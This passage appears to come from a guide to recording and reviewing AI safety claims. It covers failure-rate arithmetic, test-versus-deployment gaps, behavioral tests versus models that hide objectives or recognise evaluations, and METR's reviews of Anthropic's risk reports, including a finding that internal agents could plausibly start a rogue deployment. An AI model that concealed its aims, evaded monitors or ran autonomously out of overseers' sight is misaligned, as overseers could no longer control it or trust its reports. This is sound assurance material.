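| Expiry | July 13, 2026, or the next change to the payment server | July 13, 2026, or the next change to the payment server or the model |
| Limitation | The records do not show how reliably the check blocks oversized refunds. | The check could still let through up to 6% of oversized requests. The threshold suits a pilot, not a general release. |

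### Errors in combining figures

Multiplying the failure rates of several controls gives the rate at which they all fail only if the controls fail independently. Suppose the payment check misses 10% of oversized refunds and the daily report misses 20%. If those failures are independent, 2% of oversized refunds will get past both.

Consider 100 oversized refunds. The check misses 10 of them, and the report would miss 20. If the check's 10 misses are all among the report's 20, then 10 refunds get past both controls. If none overlap, no refund does. The joint failure rate can therefore be anything from 0 to 0.1. In general, for failure rates a and b, it lies between

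max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b).

Controls in one system often share a weakness. If the server misreads a $500 request as $5.00 and the report copies that reading, the refund passes the check and also looks harmless to the person reading the report. Bloomfield and Rushby call it simplistic to multiply two failure rates of 1 in 10,000 to get 1 in 100 million. They argue that some situations are hard for every system, and that nobody can feasibly validate full independence, though modest confidence in it is possible.

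Measuring the controls together avoids assuming that they fail independently. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a guide from an industry body for leading AI developers, recommends testing controls singly to locate a weak part and in combination to find problems that appear only when the parts interact. For the refund agent, the engineers would count the oversized refunds that get past both the check and the report. If none did in 60 attempts, the upper bound on the pair's failure rate would be 0.060, no better than the check's own. Multiplying 0.060 by 0.060 would give 0.0036, but supporting that figure directly would take more than 1,000 joint attempts without a failure. Until somebody runs a joint test, the safe figure for the pair is the failure rate of the better control, 10% in the example above.

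A monitor's detection rate can mislead in a similar way if it leaves out coverage. Suppose a monitor reads 90% of all sessions and catches 80% of the harmful ones it reads. If 1,000 harmful sessions are spread evenly, it reads 900 and catches 720, or 72% overall, and fewer if some alerts never reach a person. If they aren't spread evenly, the overall rate could be as high as 80%, if the monitor reads every harmful session, or as low as zero, if they all fall in the 10% it doesn't read. An attacker who knew about the gap would use those unread sessions. "Detects 80% of harmful sessions" is therefore an overstatement, even if the test was excellent.

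### When the test differs from the product

In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven chatbots. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate overall, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. When the researchers asked how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

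The researchers had done part of their work through Anthropic's application programming interface (API), which lets other software send questions to Claude directly. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's key safeguards may therefore not have been active. The researchers answered that they had separately compared Claude's answers through the API and the web interface and found them comparable.

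On Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, a banner links to the voting resource TurboVote when users ask about registration, polling places or election dates, according to Financial Express' *Claude will answer ‘Where do I vote?’ and deliver election results* (2026), but a program that collects answers through the API has no page where the banner could appear. In *AI Election Policy*, Prem and Kshirsagar (2026) list the banner and web searches for current information among Anthropic's election safeguards, but they did not test whether any company's safeguards work.

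The researchers' comparison weakens Anthropic's objection but doesn't settle it. Claude could give the same wrong deadline on both interfaces, and a voter who followed the banner might still find the right deadline. Judging the comparison requires the number of questions, the error rate on each interface, and whether the graders took the banner into account. Anthropic is better placed to resolve the dispute, because it can look up which safeguards run on which interface. Its statement that they "may not have been active" leaves the public uncertain when the company could give a definite answer.

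On October 14, Anthropic announced that later that month Claude would start answering voting questions with official data from the nonprofit Democracy Works. An error rate for the whole of October could therefore combine answers from before and after the change, and a matrix would have to include the date of each answer to separate them.

A control matrix would list the API and the website in separate rows. Other companies build products on the API, so errors there matter even if the website is better protected. The October result is direct evidence against a claim that voting answers through the API are accurate. It is also a strong reason to test the website, but weaker evidence of the website's failure rate.

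If a test is harder than real use, a pass is more convincing and a failure is less convincing. The Frontier Model Forum warns that findings may depend on how closely test conditions, including rate limits and available tools, match deployment. Many developers therefore give testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have. If the API lacked safeguards that the website had, the election test may have been harder on Claude than ordinary use, in which case the errors are weaker evidence about the website than a good result would have been.

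In early 2024, AI experts and election officials tested five models through their APIs and rated more than half of the responses inaccurate. AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) pointed out that this is not exactly how people use chatbots, so neither side should have been surprised by the argument over the results. If a developer publishes a list of the safeguards on each interface, testers can choose the right interface before they start.

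### Claims that behavioral tests cannot settle

Some mismatches are hard to find because the dangerous condition rarely comes up in testing. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that testers have hardly ever driven in snow, but whose buyer drives in snow on nearly every trip. If a share ε of the tests includes the condition, m tests miss it entirely with probability (1 − ε)^m. With snow in one test out of 10,000, a set of 1,000 tests has a 90% chance of missing it, and about 30,000 tests are needed for a 95% chance of including it at least once.

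The paper proves that no statistical method can make up for the missing cases. Let δ be the share of real use in which the condition occurs and L the difference it makes to the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worst case, any estimate of the risk in use has an average error of at least

(δL / 4)(1 − ε)^m.

If the condition occurs in half of all real use and L is 1, the 1,000 tests above leave an error of at least 0.11. The practical remedy is to test in snow, which works as long as somebody thinks of the condition. For the refund agent, the remedy might be to test amounts with a decimal comma, such as 500,00, before selling the agent to German shops.

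A control is harder to test if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Ordinary tests, however many are run, cannot show how such a model behaves when it is not being tested. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) explains that two models can behave identically during evaluation and differently in use if they can infer which situation they are in.

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (May 2026) argue that laws and standards increasingly expect evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, meaning aims that it pursues without revealing them. Behavioral tests record only what a model does, so testers cannot use them to distinguish a model with no hidden objective from one that conceals its objective throughout the test. Better questions and more attacks do not help if the model keeps its objective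 concealed.

Their argument does not apply to every safety claim. They think behavioral tests are enough to show that a model has a particular capability and to bound its bias or errors under specified conditions, but not to show that it has no hidden objectives or does not deceive. A claim can be true and still be what they call "fragile", meaning that outsiders cannot reproduce the check or that the conclusion does not follow from the evidence.

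*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compared toy models that had a hidden behavior with control models that did not. It tested them with ten attacks, such as writing the start of the model's answer for it or asking it to play another character, and collected 100 responses per model for each attack. The two kinds of model appeared to reveal the behavior at indistinguishable rates. This shows that a reasonable set of tests can completely fail to detect a hidden behavior, though ten attacks on toy models cannot show that all tests would fail on a commercial model.

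The logic of Seth and Sankarapu's argument is sound, but the argument applies fully only if concealment is perfect. A model with a 1% chance of giving itself away in each test would have a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 299 tests. Clean results are therefore evidence against concealment that sometimes slips, but a model could be good enough to avoid slips, so the strength of the evidence depends on how capable the model is.

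Google DeepMind tried to use this point in a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked either the stealth or the awareness of its own situation that it would need to cause severe harm covertly. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found that the tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did poorly on the chosen tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked these abilities in deployment. A model that doesn't alter a settings file during a test may not understand its situation, or it may understand and choose not to act. The tests could not distinguish the two. DeepMind had also not shown that the model was trying its best. The review is informative but not fully independent of the work on dependability above, because Bloomfield helped write both.

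Defenders of behavioral testing point to aviation and medical devices, where tests and safety cases support decisions about serious risks. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers know much more about how those products fail than about how AI systems fail. Aviation is also a poor example of relying on tests alone, because much of its assurance comes from understanding the design.

An alternative is to examine the model's internals. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In realistic concealment scenarios, these caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Running them requires access that outside reviewers generally lack, and Seth and Sankarapu concede that these methods are too immature to make up for the limits of behavioral testing on their own. The objection they take most seriously is that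 a successful probe could create the same unjustified confidence as a successful behavioral test. They propose combining several kinds of internal evidence, and say they would revise their position if, within two to three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without internal evidence.

Behavioral testing remains necessary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internals, still treats it as essential for fast checks during development and for deciding what deserves closer study. But it is a mistake to record its results as support for a claim about the model's aims.

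The objection that matters most for a control matrix is that developers can limit what a model can do whether or not it has a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu accept this but reply that some laws require an answer to a different question. For an online shop, though, whether the model's abilities are limited is often the more useful question, since the shop can rely on R1 without knowing the model's aims.

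The developer should therefore keep the claim about aims separate from the claims that tests can support. Suppose its engineers also set a threshold of 0.02, then run 300 sessions in which the agent could send money to the wrong account but never does.

| Claim | Enforced | Tested | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has no hidden objectives. | No: no outside mechanism ensures this. | Unknown: behavioral tests cannot settle it. | Declared |
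| Agent release 1.0 does not divert money in the specified test sessions. | No: the model applies this itself. | Yes: 0 of 300, upper bound 0.012 | Declared |
| The payment server rejects any single refund above $200 that the live agent requests by card or bank transfer, whatever the model writes. | Yes | Yes: 0 of 60, upper bound 0.060 | Tested |

The entry for hidden objectives should be "unknown". "No" would be wrong because nobody has found a hidden objective, and "not applicable" would be wrong because the question applies to any model that can move money. If the engineers ran 30,000 sessions instead of 300, the bound in the row on diverting money would fall to about 0.0001, but the entry for hidden objectives would still be "unknown".

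## Independent review: what it adds and how to record it

Row R1 of the refund agent's matrix is marked "tested", but the payments engineers who built the check also chose the 60 refund requests used to test it and counted the results. If they didn't consider that the server might round $200.01 down to $200, the check could contain that mistake and the test could miss it. The next step for this row is a review by someone outside the team.

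### What a reviewer can do that the builder cannot

The builder usually knows the control better than any reviewer will, but a reviewer starts from different assumptions and has less to gain from a good result.

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's assessment would rely on. Several concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If training penalizes a model for revealing bad intentions there, the model may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report, according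 to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

Anthropic's staff could have asked themselves the same question, but they already believed the answer. METR had more reason to ask because it was about to publicly endorse a conclusion that depended on the answer.

A reviewer can also compare what a company writes with what its employees believe. METR asked to interview staff who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and that interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies. The method is sound, and a team cannot use it on itself, but one interview is weak evidence.

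Outsiders also need someone to examine evidence that a company has good reason to keep private. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more documents cannot meet this need, because many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. In 2025 METR read both the redacted and unredacted versions of Anthropic's report. It confirmed that the company had marked every cut in the public version and that the cuts were relatively small and, on balance, justified. If Anthropic had made the same claims about its own report, readers would have had no way to check them.

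### What the entry has to record

"Independently reviewed: yes" is as vague as "refunds above the limit are blocked". Six facts make the entry useful.

| Fact | What to write | What a bare "reviewed" could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Name, employer and reporting line | The reviewer works for the engineer who built the control. |
| Payment | Who paid, and any other business between the two parties | The reviewer's firm also sells the developer's products. |
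| Access | What the reviewer opened or tried, and what they took on trust | The reviewer read a slide deck. |
| Version and controls | The release and the rows examined | The review covered last year's release or a different control. |
| Conclusion | The reviewer's own words, including any disagreement | The reviewer found the evidence weak. |
| Redactions | What the developer removed, what it had the right to block, and whether the cuts affected the conclusion | The public cannot see the most important evidence. |

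The review's conclusion matters most because a reviewer who finds the refund test worthless has still reviewed it. The matrix needs a rule for this case, or a damning review would raise the control to the highest status.

The three separate columns can record a review that contradicts earlier entries. If the reviewer concludes that the refund test does not support the claim, the entry under "independently reviewed" is "yes", followed by that conclusion. The entry under "tested" goes back to "unknown", and the row's status falls to "enforced". If the reviewer finds that the check is off, "enforced" becomes "no" and the status falls to "declared". A row can therefore reach the status "independently reviewed" only if the reviewer found that the evidence supports the earlier entries.

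A favorable review does not authorize a launch. A reviewer may agree that the check misses at most 6% of oversized refunds but still think that 6% is far too many for a general release.

### Internal audit, outside review and certification

An internal auditor works for the developer but not for the team that built the control. Internal audit is quick and cheap, and the auditor can read confidential records without lawyers negotiating access first. But the auditor and the builder share an employer, and an awkward finding may delay a launch they both want. A separate reporting line helps, so Srivastava gives internal teams that have one the second-highest grade for independence, I2.

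Anthropic has such a group, its Alignment Stress-Testing team, which reviewed the 2025 sabotage report. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company released that review together with METR's. METR had received a draft of the internal review while it was working on its own review. That surely saved time, but it also makes agreement between the two weaker evidence than agreement between reviewers who had never seen each other's work.

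In an outside review, a separate organization reaches a conclusion about the particular case, often with reservations, instead of applying a pass mark. This suits new kinds of claims, for which nobody has agreed on a list of requirements.

Certification needs such a list because a certifier checks a company against published requirements and issues a certificate if it meets enough of them, as HITRUST does for information security. Buyers can compare certified companies without reading a long report on each, but a certificate, like a SOC 2 report, may not cover the control they care about. Its reliability also depends on the quality of the assessment, so a buyer should ask for the assessor's report and check that it describes the tests.

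### Four levels of assurance

Outside reviews can vary greatly in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit of a leading AI company can give.

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about the properties of a particular system. | The baseline for the most capable AI systems generally |
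| AAL-2 | The auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company. | A near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art |
| AAL-3 | The auditor takes still fewer assumptions for granted. | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out deception by the company on any matter large enough to affect the findings. | Not yet feasible |

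When the proposal appeared in January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level of audit anyone was doing. An AAL-1 audit cannot rule out that a company has withheld something important, so a matrix entry should not imply that it does. The levels apply to audits, not to controls. A company with poor controls could undergo an AAL-2 audit, and the auditor would be quite confident that the controls were poor.

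The proposal covers whole companies because a model can cause harm even if it is never released. An auditor who tests only the product on sale would miss how employees use newer models, how the company protects its models from theft, and who decides whether a release is safe. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for examining one part and drawing a conclusion about the whole. A salesperson would make the same error by describing the entire refund agent as reviewed when a reviewer had examined only R1 in its matrix.

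Brundage and colleagues, like Srivastava, tie evidence to the state of the system. They want each finding to include the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one no longer holds. They would combine occasional deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance, with reviews after major changes and automated monitoring of settings that change daily.

Several of the paper's many co-authors work at organizations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, which would have more work if companies followed its advice. That is a reason to examine its case for audits more closely, though the levels are useful whoever does the auditing.

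### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's published arguments about risk five times in just over a year, so its reviews are the best public record of what outside review of an AI company looks like in practice.

| Published | Subject | What METR worked from | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers, one structured staff interview | Agreed that the risk was very low |
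| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, in two versions of the report | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and found several supporting claims weak |
| May 2026 | Automation of research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | The report, further non-public material, some information from the previous review | Agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate |
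| October 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited |
| November 2026 | Automation of research by the models of July 2026 | Private risk report, about 11 weeks of access to internal data, staff interviews | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

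The first review also involved negotiation over the text. METR's earlier draft listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic fixed many of them, and the published review lists three significant issues and nine minor ones. METR's main remaining objection was that Opus 4 might pursue a bad aim by something like instinct, without stating it in the reasoning that monitors read, though METR still thought this unlikely to lead to serious sabotage. METR also said it had taken on trust Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into training the newer model, because it could not verify them directly.

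The March 2026 review shows why an entry needs to name the exact version of the report reviewed. Anthropic shared its report on February 11, METR sent back a draft review on February 25, and Anthropic supplied a revised report on March 3. METR reviewed both versions. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it dropped two significant issues and six minor ones because of the revision. On its summary page, METR recommends reading the review of the February version, because it assesses the report as METR first received it. If a developer wrote only "reviewed by METR, March 2026", readers could mistake the milder review of the revised report for a review of the weaker February version.

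Someone who had only the company's summary would not have thought of some of the objections. To show that Opus 4.6 could not yet do a junior researcher's job, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought it could be made to do so within three months. METR pointed out that five of the 16 had at first said this was likely or already possible. They changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR could not tell whether the follow-up had cleared up a misunderstanding or put pressure on people whose answers were inconvenient.

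METR also wrote that it was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests, and much else depended on that claim. It would have been less confident in its overall agreement if the model had not already been public for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but it comes from outside the report, and it doesn't exist yet on the day a company releases a new model.

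In May the gap between the claim and its evidence became the main finding. METR thought a staff survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. METR also assessed the changes Anthropic was planning and, in its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

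After this review, a company could truthfully announce that METR agreed with its conclusion. A matrix would record that the claim may well be true, that the evidence offered for it was inadequate, and that the entry under "tested" is "unknown".

The October review had the narrowest basis of the five. METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call it relatively lightweight and say they worked solely from Anthropic's internal report. They found that report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They attributed the low risk only in small part to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring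 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR agreed that the risk is low mostly because the models could not yet do enough damage. Its agreement therefore cannot raise the status of any of Anthropic's monitors and should not be recorded in their rows. It should expire when a more capable model arrives.

METR had far more information for its November review. From August 12 to October 29, it examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models and interviewed staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A companion analysis estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it found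 that the company's public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A reviewer with only the August report would have had little chance of finding this.

All five reviews can be summarized as "low risk", but the reasons changed a great deal. In 2025, METR thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was strong enough to support that conclusion. A year later, it relied mostly on the limits of the models. The entry should therefore quote a reviewer's reasons as well as the verdict.

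### METR's report on four companies

All of these reviews began with an argument written by Anthropic. In May 2026 METR published a Frontier Risk Report that instead began with METR's own questions and covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used those models themselves. METR studied what the models could do, how well aligned they were and how the companies monitored them.

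It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs autonomously without people knowing. This weakens the case for treating internal use as safe by default, though it is not a finding that any agent had started such a deployment.

A control matrix can use little of this conclusion directly, because the conclusion describes a risk at four companies and each row describes one control at one company. A row on monitoring at Anthropic or Google would need METR's findings about that company's own monitor, including its version and the share of activity it covered. Other developers can treat the report as a reason to investigate their own agents, but not as evidence about them.

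### Objections to reviews that companies arrange

Developers usually choose their reviewers and often pay them. Credit ratings are the usual example of the risk this creates. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. An agency that was too strict could lose business to a competitor, so agencies were under pressure to be lenient even if no one asked for a better rating.

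AI companies have begun to create similar ties. Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator", an outside group that works inside the company with access like an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Their concern is reasonable, because an evaluator that also has a large partnership with the company could lose both the partnership and its fee over a harsh report.

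Someone has to pay for reviews, and companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, but financial auditing has rules and a regulator that oversees the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want something similar for AI: mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry. They also call for a body to audit the auditors, modeled on the PCAOB, and for payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

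METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although KSL reports that AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them, including for research and engineering. METR still depends on companies for access, and a company that dislikes a review may be able to decline the next one.

Control over publication is a related worry. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's reviews of March and October 2026. It vetoed neither, and both contain criticism that must have been unwelcome. We cannot tell from published reviews how often companies use such a right, because a vetoed review never appears. The March review had a partial safeguard, since Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was under way, and people would have noticed if nothing had followed.

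Anthropic has since loosened its terms. On October 15 it announced that six METR employees would have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to its own risk assessors'. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Other evaluators have weaker rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which summarizes a TechCrunch story, describes three tiers. Groups in the lowest, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio and METR would look the same in a matrix that records only "outside evaluator".

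Six people are also very few for a company of Anthropic's size. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell compares them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks and expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. John Strand, who owns another security firm, welcomes the same arrangement as the kind of oversight people have been asking for. Both can be right, because six people can examine a few dozen controls properly, but the company or the press may describe the result as a review of everything. Listing the rows they examined and leaving the rest at "unknown" largely prevents that misunderstanding.

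Redactions are harder to deal with, and counting them helps little. Anthropic cut five passages from its report on Opus 4.6, and METR said that they had little influence on its conclusions. Infobae reports that in November the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than METR thinks ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said that details of what is driving the acceleration are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

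The second reason is serious because publishing the evidence might increase the risk that the review was meant to assess. But when evidence is withheld, readers need to know how much of the conclusion rests on it. METR said whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information, and a matrix entry should include the same information, so that readers can distinguish a review with five redactions, none important to the conclusion, from one with most of the key evidence redacted.

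Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks outside evaluators have a valuable role but worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies do not make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Without such methods, an auditor can offer only an opinion, and if the evidence is secret, nobody else can learn from that opinion or correct it.

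The doubt is justified for claims about a model's aims, and METR's difficulty in judging Anthropic's alignment tests supports it. It applies much less to a claim as easy to disprove as R1. Writing controls as separate, falsifiable rows gives reviewers more claims like R1 to examine. It doesn't give them a method for examining claims that are harder to disprove, so a review of those claims should include the word "judgment" in its conclusion.

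### Moving the refund agent's row to "independently reviewed"

The refund agent's developer asks its security team to review R1. The team neither built nor runs the check, and it reports to the general counsel, while the payments engineers report to the head of product. From May 4 to 8, 2026, two team members read the code, open the log entry for each of the 60 forced refunds and confirm that the check itself rejected every one.

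They also notice that the smallest amount in the test was $205. A server that rounded to whole dollars would have passed the test and still paid $200.01. They send ten more requests through test customers, including one for $200.01 and one for $10,000, and the check rejects all ten. These requests add little to the measured result, because ten rejections alone leave a failure rate of up to 31% plausible, but they cover amounts that the engineers had left out.

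| Fact | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reviewer | Two members of the developer's security team, which reports to the general counsel |
| Payment | The developer pays their salaries. Neither has a bonus tied to the launch. |
| Access | Source code, live settings, check log, test plan and results, and ten requests of their own. They took the payment company's statement on trust. |
| Version and controls | Agent release 1.0 and payment server release 3.4, row R1 only |
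| Conclusion | "The records support the claim and the stated upper bound of 0.060. We did not assess whether that bound is acceptable for a general release." |
| Redactions | None in the internal report. The version for customers omits the source code, which does not affect the conclusion. |

On May 11 the release manager reads the full report, copies the conclusion into the matrix word for word and confirms the change. The claim, scope, configuration and owner stay the same.

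| Field | April 27, 2026 | May 11, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Settings export, deployment record, access list, check log, payment statement, test plan, results of both tests | The same records and the security team's report of May 8 |
| Enforced | Yes | Yes |
| Tested | Yes: 0 of 60 forced refunds paid, upper bound 0.060, threshold 0.10 | Unchanged |
| Independently reviewed | Unknown | Yes: internal security team, evidence supports the claim |
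| Status | Tested | Independently reviewed |
| Expiry | July 13, 2026, or the next change to the payment server or the model | Unchanged |
| Limitation | The check could still let through up to 6% of oversized requests. The threshold suits a pilot, not a general release. | The same, and no one outside the company has reviewed the check. |

The review does not change the expiry date, because the evidence the reviewers examined still dates from April. A new model would return both the review entry and the "tested" entry to "unknown".

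This review adds nothing to rows R2 to R4. A shop with a lot of money at stake might want an outside firm to repeat the work on R1, and the entry lists which records to ask for.

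## Writing limitation statements

The refund agent's developer now has a reviewed control and wants to advertise it in a brochure. A shop owner who reads the brochure will probably never see the limitations recorded for R1 in the matrix, so the brochure needs its own limitation statement.

### What to include

*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) proposes a way to grade the safety claims in AI companies' public documents. A document loses marks for referring to "our models" without naming a version, or for presenting uncertainty as reassurance. Samadi gives the most weight to how well a document explains safeguards and the risk that remains after them, because many public claims fail on this criterion.

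A limitation statement needs six parts. For R1 they would be as follows.

| Part | Entry for R1 |
|---|---|
| Configuration covered | Agent release 1.0 and payment server release 3.4, in web chat |
| Test conditions | On April 27, 2026, engineers forced 60 card and bank refunds above $200, using test customers. |
| Not covered | Store credit is untested. In one week in April, 67 of 318 email refunds were missing from the check's log. |
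| Source of the evidence | The payments engineers ran the test, and the internal security team examined the records. |
| Expiry | July 13, 2026, or the next change to the payment server or the model |
| What not to conclude | That an oversized refund is impossible, or that a customer cannot get more than $200 through several smaller refunds |

If the engineers know that the server doesn't check store credit, they should write "the check does not cover store credit" rather than "untested", which suggests that a control exists and may well work.

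Writers most often leave out the last part, the conclusion to rule out, because they have to guess how someone will misread a claim that is clear to them. It is easier to show the claim to a colleague from another department and ask what they think it guarantees. If the colleague answers "customers can't get more than $200 out of it", the limitation statement should rule out that conclusion.

The brochure should include only the limits that could change a buyer's decision, because a list of forty caveats hides the two that matter to a shop. The matrix can hold the rest.

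### Matching verbs to statuses

A small change of verb can raise a claim by one or two statuses.

| Status | Wording that fits | Wording that claims too much |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | "We plan to block refunds above $200." | "The payment server blocks refunds above $200." |
| Enforced | "A $200 limit is switched on for card and bank refunds in web chat." | "A $200 limit prevents oversized refunds." |
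| Tested | "The server blocked all 60 forced attempts in our April test." | "The server reliably blocks oversized refunds." |
| Independently reviewed | "The test records were examined by our internal security team." | "Our refund limit has been audited." |

The tense also matters, because "blocked" describes what happened in April, while "blocks" makes a claim about every future request. R1 uses the present tense, but the matrix shows its status and evidence alongside it. A brochure has no status column, so the verb has to show how much the developer knows.

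Some words nearly always claim too much:

- "Ensures" and "guarantees" cover every future case, which no test does.
- "Prevents" is fine for a control's purpose. As a description of its results, it means that the control never fails.
- "Audited" suggests an outside firm working to a published standard.
- "Verified" leaves out who checked and how.
- "Robust" has no threshold.
- "Monitored" needs a percentage beside it.

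### Rewriting a sentence about the refund agent

Suppose the draft brochure contains this sentence: "Our independently audited safeguards ensure that the agent never overpays a customer."

1. "Our independently audited payment check ensures that the agent never pays a refund above $200." "Safeguards" could have meant anything. "Overpays" was also too broad, since a $150 refund on a $40 order is an overpayment that this check would let through.

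2. "Our independently audited payment check blocked all 60 refunds above $200 that our engineers forced in April 2026." The result replaces "ensures" and "never". Readers can now see how large the test was and who ran it.

3. "In web chat, our independently audited payment check blocked all 60 card and bank refunds above $200 that our engineers forced in April 2026." A shop that pays refunds as store credit can tell that the result doesn't apply to it. The new words come first because people who shorten a sentence tend to cut the end.

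4. "In web chat, our payment check blocked all 60 card and bank refunds above $200 that our engineers forced in April 2026. Our internal security team examined the records." The security team's work does count as an independent review in the matrix, where the entry names the team. In a brochure, "independently audited" would make most people think of an outside firm.

5. The developer then adds the known gaps and the remaining risk: "Some email refunds bypass the check, and we have not tested store credit. The check could still miss up to 6% of oversized requests."

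6. Finally it adds the versions and the expiry date: "These results apply to agent release 1.0 and payment server release 3.4 until July 13, 2026, or until we change the server or the model."

The revised statement is five sentences long instead of one, and the sales team may reasonably object that a competitor's brochure still uses the word "ensures". On a slide with room for one sentence, the developer could use "In web chat, our payment check blocked all 60 card and bank refunds above $200 in an April 2026 test that did not cover email or store credit." Some shops will still prefer the competitor's promise, but the developer can defend this sentence, unlike the original, after a $500 refund goes wrong.

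### The caveats in the UK's Zero Energy report

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published an unusually good set of caveats on December 1, 2026. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network for models to attack). The network belongs to a fictional research company and has no deliberately planted way in. Each model started on a machine with network access but no login and had to recover an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that attackers can often use in its place.

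OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The 95% interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate, calculated as in the refund test, extends down to 74% and applies only to this network.

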